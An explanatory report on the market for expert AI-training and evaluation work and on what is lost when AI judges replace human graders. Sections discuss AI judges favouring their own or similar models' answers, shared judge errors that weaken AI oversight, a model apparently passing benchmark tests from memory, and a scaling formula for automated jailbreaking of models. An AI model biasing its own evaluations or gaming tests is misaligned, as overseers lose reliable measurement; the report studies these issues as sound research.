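Scale AI grew on the older kind of annotation work, combining software with huge pools of generalists who labelled images and text, according to Sacra's investor research piece *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*. The leading AI companies now want smaller groups of verified experts for reasoning and safety work. Malone (2026) says in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that this professional work took off during 2026.

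A feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), gives the best account of the reasons. Models improved fastest at programming because a computer can run code and report whether it works, which lets a model learn by trial and error. No such automatic test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down in detail what good work in their field looks like.

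A rubric is worth more to a developer than a single grade because an AI judge can keep reusing it.

Pay varies enormously:

- AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by a union and an advocacy group, found a median of $15 an hour.
- Malone puts the rate for specialised professionals at $100 an hour or more.
- Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 and beyond.
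- Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies, has paid poets $150, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*.

The survey figure is a median, but the others are rates at the top of the market, so comparing them exaggerates the gap between a typical labeller and a typical expert.

### How much money, and how many people

| Company | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
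|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion a year, end of 2024 | Aiming for over $1 billion in 2026 |
| Mercor | $100 million a year, March 2025 | $2 billion a year, June 2026 |
| Handshake, AI training only | $5–10 million a year, 2025 | Nearly $1 billion a year, 2026 |

Scale's earlier figure is an estimate by Sacra, and its target comes from Faisal (2026), *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports Mercor's rate for March 2025 and that it had passed $450 million by September. The June 2026 rate comes from 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting on Mercor's financial documents.

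That reporting appeared in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Two people familiar with the finances of Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, told The Information that it was taking in money from AI training at an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January.

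Some of this growth is business that Scale lost. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale, and rival AI companies became reluctant to send Scale their unreleased models and test criteria. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year before it pulled back. But Mercor and Handshake together added almost $3 billion to their annual rates. Even if Scale's entire $1.5 billion had gone to these two, it would explain only about half of the increase.

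These companies are private, so outsiders can't check the numbers against audited accounts. An annual rate is also one recent month multiplied by twelve. Mercor's June rate implies about $167 million for that month, but it averaged $102 million a month over the half-year. Projects can stop overnight, so revenue may not stay at the June level.

The figures are also gross, so they include what Mercor pays its workers. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, points out that contractors get 60–70% of the money, which leaves Mercor with $600–800 million of its $2 billion. Investors should care about the smaller number, but the larger one is more useful for judging whether developers still pay people. It implies that $1.2–1.4 billion a year was going to human workers, or $3.3–3.8 million a day. In November 2025, Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* put Mercor's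 payments at just over $1.5 million a day, so they seem to have more than doubled in seven months.

Headcounts are much smaller when they include only people who are working, not everyone who has signed up. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says the company's network contains more than five million experts. According to the Verge feature, the company said that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, well under 1% of that number. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors during 2025, four-fifths of them in the United States, and that some work ten hours a week while others work 40 or more.

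The weekly headcount and revenue for early 2026 imply that each person working in a given week earned about $500 on average, equivalent to ten hours at $50. The people in the union survey earned about $435 for a median of 29 paid hours. For most people, this work probably doesn't pay a professional salary, whatever the advertised hourly rate.

### A day's work

The Verge feature draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, whom it calls Katya, was a journalist and then a content marketer until AI took over much of that work. An AI interviewer called Melvin assessed her for Mercor. She then joined several hundred people on a project for an unnamed client.

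Katya's job was to invent a request a user might make, write the ideal answer, and list everything that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and someone else then reviewed it. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

Her next project was to assess chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English. Whenever a manager announced a new batch of tasks, everyone would drop what they were doing and race through them until none were left. The project after that was almost identical to her first, except that her request now had to make the model fail. She got no extra time and was paid $8 an hour less.

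Buyers often want only tasks that current models can't do. Workers call these tasks "stumpers", and writing them gets harder as models improve. One retail specialist had to write a request for an inventory dashboard that a model couldn't fulfill. Her time limit fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half.

Larger projects recreate a whole workplace. Teams of consultants, lawyers or bankers act out a company's business and produce a hundred or more files, for instance about a fictional mining firm considering a move into data centres. Another team uses the files to write tasks that a model fails, then writes the rubrics and ideal answers. One worker recalled spending 16-hour days making the files.

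Low-skilled work hasn't disappeared either. A former online tutor who lost his job to a chatbot was playing one-minute recordings at a tenth of normal speed to mark, to the millisecond, when each speaker started and stopped.

Time pressure affects the quality of the work developers buy. In the union survey, more than half of the workers who had a target time said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been properly trained for. People who agree to talk to a union or a journalist may be unhappier than average. Still, a careless mistake in a rubric does more damage than one in a grade, because an AI judge will apply it to every answer it scores.

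The pressure also makes it hard to tell how much of the work is human. When her limit fell, the retail specialist switched off the software that monitored her screen and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder for them. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded AI-written. The data companies forbid this because they sell verified human expertise, but a developer can't easily detect it and is still billed for human work.

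Other workers under-reported their hours. A television writer who feared being removed from his project turned off the timer and finished his tasks unpaid. Official hours therefore leave out some human labour and include some work done by AI, and nobody knows which error is larger.

### Who lost work, and to what

If AI were replacing annotators, layoffs would seem the obvious place to look. Most of the known cuts turn out to have another explanation.

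In September 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, dismissed about 500 generalist "tutors", who labelled and wrote training data. It said it would instead expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. It didn't say whether AI would take over the generalists' tasks.

The cuts to Google's contracted raters are the most likely case of AI replacing human annotators. In 2025, GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, let go of more than 200 people who assessed Google's AI products. Wired reported that internal documents indicated a plan to use the raters' work to train a system that would rate answers automatically. That shows an intention to automate the job, but not that the system was already doing it when the raters left.

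Mercor's work for Meta is the clearest case in which AI did not take over the work. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that a project called Musen ended in November 2025. More than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, and several of them had recently heard that it would last until the end of the year. Mercor blamed "project scope changes", according to an email seen by Business Insider, and soon offered workers a similar project called Nova.

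Futurism's *Short Changed* calls the two projects extremely similar, apart from the pay. Musen paid $21 an hour and Nova started at $16, 24% less. Mercor called Business Insider's information "inaccurate" but wouldn't say which part. If the report is right, people kept doing much the same work for less money. Meta later suspended all its work with Mercor, but 茄子 attributes that to a security breach in March 2026.

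Scale AI's troubles have more to do with its customers. In July 2025 it cut 14% of its staff and stopped working with 500 of its thousands of contractors. Scale's interim chief executive blamed excessive hiring and "shifts in market demand", according to OODA Loop. In December 2026 Scale cut dozens more jobs from the team that serves the leading AI developers. Faisal links this to developers doing more of their data work themselves, which would reduce a supplier's revenue without necessarily reducing the amount of human work. Appen, an Australian company that grew through large-scale labelling, had already lost its Google contract in 2024, when Google was reviewing its suppliers.

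Automation often causes no layoffs, so these cases don't show that AI has replaced few annotators. A developer that adopts an AI judge stops ordering human grades for its next test. Many of the judge's verdicts, like most of the 55,000 in the Japanese medical study, would never have been human work.

### Why spending can rise while AI takes over tasks

Cheaper grading makes each new task and rubric more useful, so developers may want many more of them. In an example with invented numbers, a developer has 100 test tasks. An expert takes five hours to write each one, at $100 an hour. The developer collects 20 answers to each task, and a person takes an hour to grade each answer, at $50. Then an AI judge takes over the grading at ten cents an answer.

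| | People grade | AI grades the same tasks | AI grades four times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Experts' writing | $50,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Human grading | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| AI grading | $0 | $200 | $800 |
| **Total** | **$150,000** | **$50,200** | **$200,800** |
| **Hours of human work** | **2,500** | **500** | **2,000** |

AI now does all the grading, which used to be two-thirds of the cost. If the developer keeps the same 100 tasks, its spending on people falls by two-thirds. But each task now costs about $500 instead of $1,500, and if the developer responds by ordering 400, it spends a third more on people than before.

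Human work still falls in the last column, from 2,500 hours to 2,000, because the remaining work pays twice as much per hour. The developer would need 300 tasks to keep its spending on people unchanged and 500 to keep their hours unchanged. Revenue at a company like Mercor can therefore rise even as the total hours people work fall. The people doing the work also change, since someone who graded answers for $50 an hour may not be able to write the rubrics.

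Demand could plausibly grow this much. A developer that trains a model with a rubric may use it thousands of times, so a good rubric can be worth a high price. Developers also need harder tasks once models get nearly everything on a test right, because the test no longer separates good models from better ones. Foody argues that there is plenty left to cover, because the United States alone has more than 800 occupations and every company has its own procedures and standards.

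Foody also claims that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. He had an incentive to say so, because he was announcing that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Investors elsewhere are also betting on growing demand. Osawa reports in *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* that one Chinese data company reached a $1 billion valuation on $30 million of orders. A valuation of 33 times orders reflects investors' hopes and is weak evidence that demand will grow.

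The same process can also reverse. If AI starts drafting the rubrics in the example and an expert needs one hour per task instead of five, the 400 tasks require only $40,000 of expert time. The developer would have to order 2,000 tasks to spend as much on people as before. Each further round of automation requires another large jump in demand to keep that spending level, and at some point the developer will run out of tasks worth adding. The published figures can't show how close that point is, because none of these companies reports how many tasks it sells or how many hours each one takes.

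### Training, testing and Mercor's own forecast

More of this money appears to pay for training models than for testing them. The Information found that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor sells them both training data and evaluation but doesn't publish how much revenue comes from each. The two products can be identical, since a developer can use a task and its rubric to train a model or to test one. A developer shouldn't use the same task for both, because a model trained on a test will get a misleadingly high score.

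Total revenue and the demand for human help with testing can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers spend $1.8 billion on training data and $200 million on tests. If spending on tests doubles and spending on training data falls by a quarter, the total drops from $2 billion to $1.75 billion, even though people are doing twice as much evaluation work.

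Training could need less human feedback if developers rely more on simulated workplaces, where software can often check whether an agent has finished its task. In 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. People still have to build these environments and decide what counts as success, but a model can then practise in them many times without anyone grading each attempt.

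Mercor's forecasts to investors suggest it expects to depend less on contractors. According to 茄子, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Contractors now receive about 67 cents of each dollar customers pay, and by 2030 they could receive at most 44. Mercor's revenue would then have to be about 50% higher than now to keep their total pay from falling.

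## What is lost when people are removed

A developer that replaces human graders with AI can save a lot of money and still get grades that are right just as often. But it may lose things that average accuracy doesn't measure, such as a second opinion whose mistakes differ from the AI's, or a person who can explain why a product was released.

### Independent error

A second grader helps most when its mistakes differ from the first grader's. Suppose two AI judges are each wrong on 10% of items. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of items. If they always make the same mistakes, both are wrong on 10%, and comparing their verdicts reveals nothing. Between these extremes, the share depends on the correlation r between their errors:

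both wrong = 0.01 + 0.09 × r

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

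Random picking is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Shared errors still make voting less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time, so this is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answer.

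Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. With that correlation, the two judges in the first example would both be wrong on 6% of items. A standard formula converts the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

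effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that figure above 1.8.

Faulty answer keys may explain part of this. If a key is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to make the same mistake. If 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge made real, independent mistakes on 3.3% of the pairs, the measured accuracy would be 92% and the measured correlation 0.56, the same figures Hossain and colleagues found. They used the second version of RewardBench, in which models supplied some of the labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows that the problem can be this large on a difficult image-recognition test, where 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled.

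Wrong labels are a less likely explanation for the results on a second dataset, which covers safety. The same three judges disagreed with 29% of its labels, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The judges probably share an idea of what is safe that differs from the dataset's. If so, a developer that used all three would mostly get the same opinion three times.

People also share errors, but apparently fewer than AI judges do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compared nine AI judges with people on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The nine judges together provided as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while ten human labels provided as much as 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels. When all nine judges agreed on an answer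 in the main dataset, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

Mixing models recovers some of the lost independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3%. On the safety dataset, where the leading models were only slightly better than the small ones, the mixed group did best, scoring 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the panel of three.

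Human review of a sample is a better fix, provided the sample includes items on which the judges agree. Developers have an obvious reason to send people the disagreements, but the errors that all the judges share are among the items they agree on. If 9% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, a careful reviewer who checks 30 of them has a 94% chance of finding at least one error.

### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers or those of related models. A judge that often picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average score of 8 and a rival's 7, while trusted graders give them 7.6 and 7. By the graders' scores, the judge's answers deserve a lead of 0.6 points, so the other 0.4 points of the judge's one-point lead are bias.

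Researchers have tried several ways to separate the two. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted scores, as in the example. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether a judge prefers its own wrong answers to equally wrong answers from a similar model. This comparison helps distinguish favouritism from ordinary error, because a model that gets a question wrong will often misjudge other answers to it too.

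*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, compares how each AI judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher. If the outside judges were also ranking answers of their own, their favouritism would push the judge's answer down and exaggerate the gap. Hiding the models' names did not help, as the bias was about 8% smaller when the judges could see them. The judges therefore seem to favour the kind of answer they would write, whether or not they know who wrote it.

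AI judges vary greatly in how much they favour their own answers. *UDA* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them. Buckley and colleagues' three clinical judges showed no systematic favouritism. Not all AI judges favour their own answers, so a developer has to measure the bias of its own judge.

Using a different model as the judge doesn't fully solve the problem. In Goel and colleagues' study, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model from Meta 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found that judges inflated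 the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Some of this is shared error, since a judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it correct whichever model gave it. Developers can fix most of the problem by collecting human labels for each pairing of judge and model, as Kim and colleagues recommend. These labels are needed most when a company uses its own judge to compare its new model with a competitor's.

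### Failures that the scores missed

People who reread work scored by automated tests often find that the scores were wrong. METR (2026) checked the scoring on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and other issues from open-source software projects. A model's fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who had written each one.

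Even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were, they would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of these fixes were badly written, while others didn't solve the problem or broke other code. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the fixes than when automated tests did.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points. The exact gap is uncertain because, with only 47 fixes, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The models also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and the newest model was from 2025.

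Automated tests can fail good work too. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 tasks from the same benchmark that an OpenAI model often failed. At least 59.4% had serious flaws. One test required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and there were signs that it had seen the solutions in training, so it may have passed some tests from memory.

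OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a team of engineers found 249, or 34%. The engineers looked only at tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so both reviews would have missed any broken tasks it didn't flag.

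The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If the engineers were right that only 66% of the tasks were sound, the model must have passed at least 14 of the 34 broken tasks in every 100. Some tests were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass them. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

Physics benchmarks have similar problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions from six of them. On three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, they traced 148 of 152 apparent model errors to bad questions, wrong reference answers or faulty grading. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

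The corrected scores warrant some caution. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, rose from 47% to 79%, but only because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The model got the equivalent of about 96 right before the correction and 91 after it. The physicists had reviewed only questions that the model failed on every attempt in an earlier run, so they had no chance to remove flawed questions that it happened to pass.

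### Errors that people made and AI found

People wrote most of these faulty tests, and other people approved many of them. Three experts reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release. AI is now good at finding such mistakes, which weakens the case for relying on human review alone.

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models compare each task's instructions, reference solution and scoring program. The models found 12 defects in a benchmark of scientific programming tasks that its creators and nine experts had already reviewed, and the creators confirmed all 12. In one case, the instructions asked for chemical codes, but the scoring program looked for drug names. On a second benchmark, five models together found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had identified independently. Checking that benchmark's 50 tasks cost less than $15.

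The results were worse for FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original set.

Published research has the same weakness. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports on an AI search for counterexamples in recent papers. In 6% of 656 papers posted before August 2026, the search found errors serious enough to require reworking a central claim. The rate was 1.5% in the next two months (only two of 137 papers), perhaps because more authors had begun checking their drafts with AI.

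AI reviewers can't always tell whether an answer key is wrong or the models share a mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 questions about images on which every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option and the key gave another. Many of the keys may be wrong. But when two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, so their agreement isn't enough to overrule the key without a person checking the image.

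These audits support keeping a second reviewer that works differently from the first. AI is a good second reviewer for a test that people wrote, but if AI wrote the test, the second reviewer should probably be a person. For standards that people set themselves, such as what a project's maintainers will accept, their verdict is also what the automated score is meant to predict.

### Range of opinion

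On some questions, a label that looks like an error may be a minority view. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) searched for mistakes in a dataset of people's choices between chatbot replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 labels as errors, but when two other models checked the same cases, all three agreed on only 38. Some of the remaining labels may be careless clicks, but others may come from people who wanted something different from a chatbot. A developer that changed them all would replace those people's preferences with Gemini's judgments.

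Average scores hide the loss of minority views when AI judges replace people. Suppose 60% of people find a reply acceptable and 40% find it offensive. Nine AI judges that each predict the majority view will all call it acceptable. All nine will be scored as accurate, and the results won't show that 40% of people objected.

Kohli's study had 100 human labels for each question, so Kohli could test whether AI judges disagree on the same questions that people do. The correlation was weak, at 0.30. But each judge had to answer with a single word, and Kohli never asked one to estimate what share of people would give each answer. A model might do much better if a developer asked it for those percentages and checked them against real responses.

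Even accurate percentages wouldn't show who disagrees. Omar and colleagues' test found models that passed overall but failed for a particular group. Kohli's comparison can't detect such failures because it treats all 100 people as interchangeable.

Human disagreement isn't always worth preserving. The law students' disagreements over the European Court of Human Rights cases, for example, may have been largely noise. Researchers can find out by asking the same people again after a few weeks. If each person repeats their earlier answers, they probably hold different views. If their answers change at random, nothing of value is lost by replacing them with a more consistent AI judge.

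Combining models from different companies doesn't fix this well because they tend to agree with each other. Training a judge on separate labels from each group may help, but people's views change, and new products raise questions that nobody has answered yet. A developer that wants to know what different groups think will have to keep asking them, though it may need to ask far fewer people if AI predicts most of the answers well.

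### Skill

People who stop doing a task may get worse at it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

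The fall of six points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could have caused some of the fall. It also covers a visual skill that doctors use under time pressure, which may fade differently from the ability to judge a legal argument or an agent's plan.

There seems to be no comparable study of people who evaluate AI. The worry is still reasonable, because the remaining human jobs demand more skill than the ones AI takes over. In the mammography study, experience mattered most when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If beginners no longer grade ordinary cases, it isn't clear how they would gain the expertise to catch unusual ones.

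Regular practice without AI is the obvious remedy for reviewers' declining skill. A company could have its reviewers grade some items before they see the AI's verdict, and plant known errors to measure how many they catch. But one reviewer's decline would be hard to notice, because reliably detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% would take about 290 planted errors before the decline and another 290 after it. Small teams would have to pool their results.

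### Someone to answer for the decision

The case for accountability rests on argument rather than measurement. A company that releases a powerful model exposes people to risks they didn't agree to. If the model harms them, they can reasonably demand an explanation and compensation. An AI system can write the explanation, but it can't pay damages, lose its job or go to prison. So someone who can bear those consequences should decide whether to release the model, and will have a personal reason to decide carefully.

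Company liability only partly replaces a human decision-maker who can be held responsible. Courts can make the company compensate victims, whoever or whatever approved the release, but this gives no particular person a strong reason to stop a bad release, and the company may not have enough money to cover a catastrophe.

A more practical worry is that the person held responsible may have no real control. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people take the blame for failures of automated systems they could barely influence, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An executive who signs off on a release after reading only an AI-written summary is in a similar position. The public knows whom to blame, but the release is no safer for having been signed.

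Accountability improves the decision only if the person who signs off has the power to refuse, enough time, and evidence that doesn't all come from the model under review or closely related models. This argument supports keeping a few people at the point of release, as Anthropic does, with enough human checking beneath them to inform their judgement. It doesn't require a person to grade every answer or approve every command.

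### Which losses can be repaired

The table ranks the losses from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Loss | Evidence | Mixing models | Human review of a sample | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that scores miss | Strong: repeated audits, many errors confirmed | Helps find candidates | Yes | Helps somewhat |
| Independent error | Strong that it exists; wrong labels blur its size | Partly | Yes, if it includes unanimous verdicts | Unproven |
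| Self-preference | Good, but its size varies widely by judge | Partly | Yes, for each judge and model | May reduce it |
| Range of opinion | Moderate: few direct tests | Little | Yes, if it includes the relevant groups | May help for known groups |
| Skill | Limited: one study, from medicine | No | Only if reviewers work unaided | Yes, regular practice |
| Accountability | An argument, with no measurement | No | Makes the decision better informed | No |

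Human review of a sample is the most useful repair and needs far fewer people than grading everything. But it depends on reviewers who can recognise a mistake even when several AI judges agree that there is none. A company that cuts human grading to a small sample should protect its reviewers' skills, even though the evidence that skills decline is thin. Regular practice without AI help costs little compared with rebuilding a team of experts, which could take years.

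## Forecasts of when human work ends

No one seems to have published a timetable for the end of human evaluation work. The closest substitutes are trends that could be extrapolated, such as the falling error rates of AI judges, and targets that AI companies have set for themselves.

### Two trends from the same judges

Norman and colleagues list the release date of each of their 21 judges, which turns their results into a rough history. Here are five of them:

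| Released | Judge | Wrong on JudgeBench | Disagreed with people on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.3% | 16.8% |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.2% | 17.1% |
| August 2025 | GPT-oss 120B | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 13.6% | 15.4% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.4% | 15.2% |

Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, the error rate on JudgeBench halved about every seven months:

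21 months / log₂(33.3 / 4.4) ≈ 7.2 months

If that continued, the best judge would be wrong about 1% of the time by the spring of 2027. Over the same 21 months, raw agreement on MT-Bench rose only from 83.2% to 84.8%. At that rate, disagreement would take about 12 years to halve.

JudgeBench leaves more room for improvement than MT-Bench. A judge's score on JudgeBench can rise until it gets every item right. MT-Bench measures only agreement with people, and GPT-4o already agreed with them slightly more often than they had agreed with each other. The flat trend on MT-Bench therefore can't be used to forecast a date, and it doesn't mean that judges have stopped improving.

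The JudgeBench trend suggests that AI judges already match skilled people or soon will, but the date is uncertain because nobody reports how often skilled people are wrong on the same items. The trend line reached human level in autumn 2024 if they are wrong 20% of the time, or in January 2026 if they are wrong 5% of the time.

A trend based on two points is also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 got about 15 of the 350 items wrong, so chance alone could put the halving time anywhere from six to nine months. The choice of end point matters far more. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 a month after Claude Opus 4.6, and it was wrong 18.8% of the time. A line from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 gives a halving time of 27 months. The decline in the table is also uneven, with errors barely falling between March 2025 and January 2026, then dropping by two-thirds in a month. Norman and colleagues didn't test some of the strongest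 models of late 2025, which may explain part of the drop. And if even 2% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect judge would appear to be wrong 2% of the time, so the trend would have to stop there.

### Attackers and targets

For red-teaming there is a formula. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had models attack other models in more than 600 pairings. They measured the ability of both sides with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and looked at how the difference between the scores affected the attacker's success. The calculation goes like this:

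1. Convert each score p to log odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the top of the scale, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 68%.
2. Subtract: gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).
3. Predict the success rate: logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

An attacker that scores the same as its target succeeds on about 31% of harmful requests when given up to 25 tries at each. The success rate falls quickly once the target scores higher.

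To forecast how people will do, Panfilov and colleagues treat a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. As new models pass that score, the formula predicts that people will succeed less and less often. But the prediction depends heavily on the assumed score:

| Assumed human score | Target scores 0.80 | Target scores 0.898 | Target scores 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 15% | 4% | 1% |
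| 0.898 | 64% | 31% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 87% | 63% | 31% |

Panfilov and colleagues don't justify the 0.898 figure where they make the forecast. It matches a well-known estimate of expert performance on the older MMLU, but that estimate assumes a different specialist answers each subject. Hardly any individual could score that high across law, chemistry and history, and one who did might still be bad at breaking models. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62, so the forecast also extends the curve well beyond the range they tested.

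A general knowledge score is a rough proxy for attacking ability. In the study, social science scores predicted attackers' success better than science and engineering scores did. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people reuse tricks from earlier problems, which their automated attackers didn't do, and that special training could make a weak model a much better attacker. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since shown that such training can help a lot.

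The proxy was also inaccurate for four of the 29 targets, early Llama models that were much harder to break than their scores implied, probably because of how Meta trained them. Where the gap is below −3.5, the formula predicts that attacks succeed at most about 0.1% of the time, but Panfilov and colleagues report only that the success rate stayed below 20%. That difference matters to a defender, who has to worry about rare successes.

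I would still expect the direction of the forecast to hold for people who work unaided.

A developer can always attack its newest model with an equally capable one, and the formula keeps that attacker's success rate at 31% while a person's falls. But people can use new models too, and a red-teamer whose tools improve every few months isn't a fixed attacker. The curve also contains no dates, so a forecaster would have to predict the scores of future models to get one.

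### Professional forecasters

Forecasting world events isn't one of the eight jobs, but it offers a rare record of AI catching up with experts on a task that needs judgement. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems, or bots, assign probabilities to the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the full series:

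| Round | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The scoring is logarithmic. If one team gives a 60% chance to an event that then happens, a 20-point lead over that team is like having given the event 73%, and a 0.26-point lead is like having given it 60.2%.

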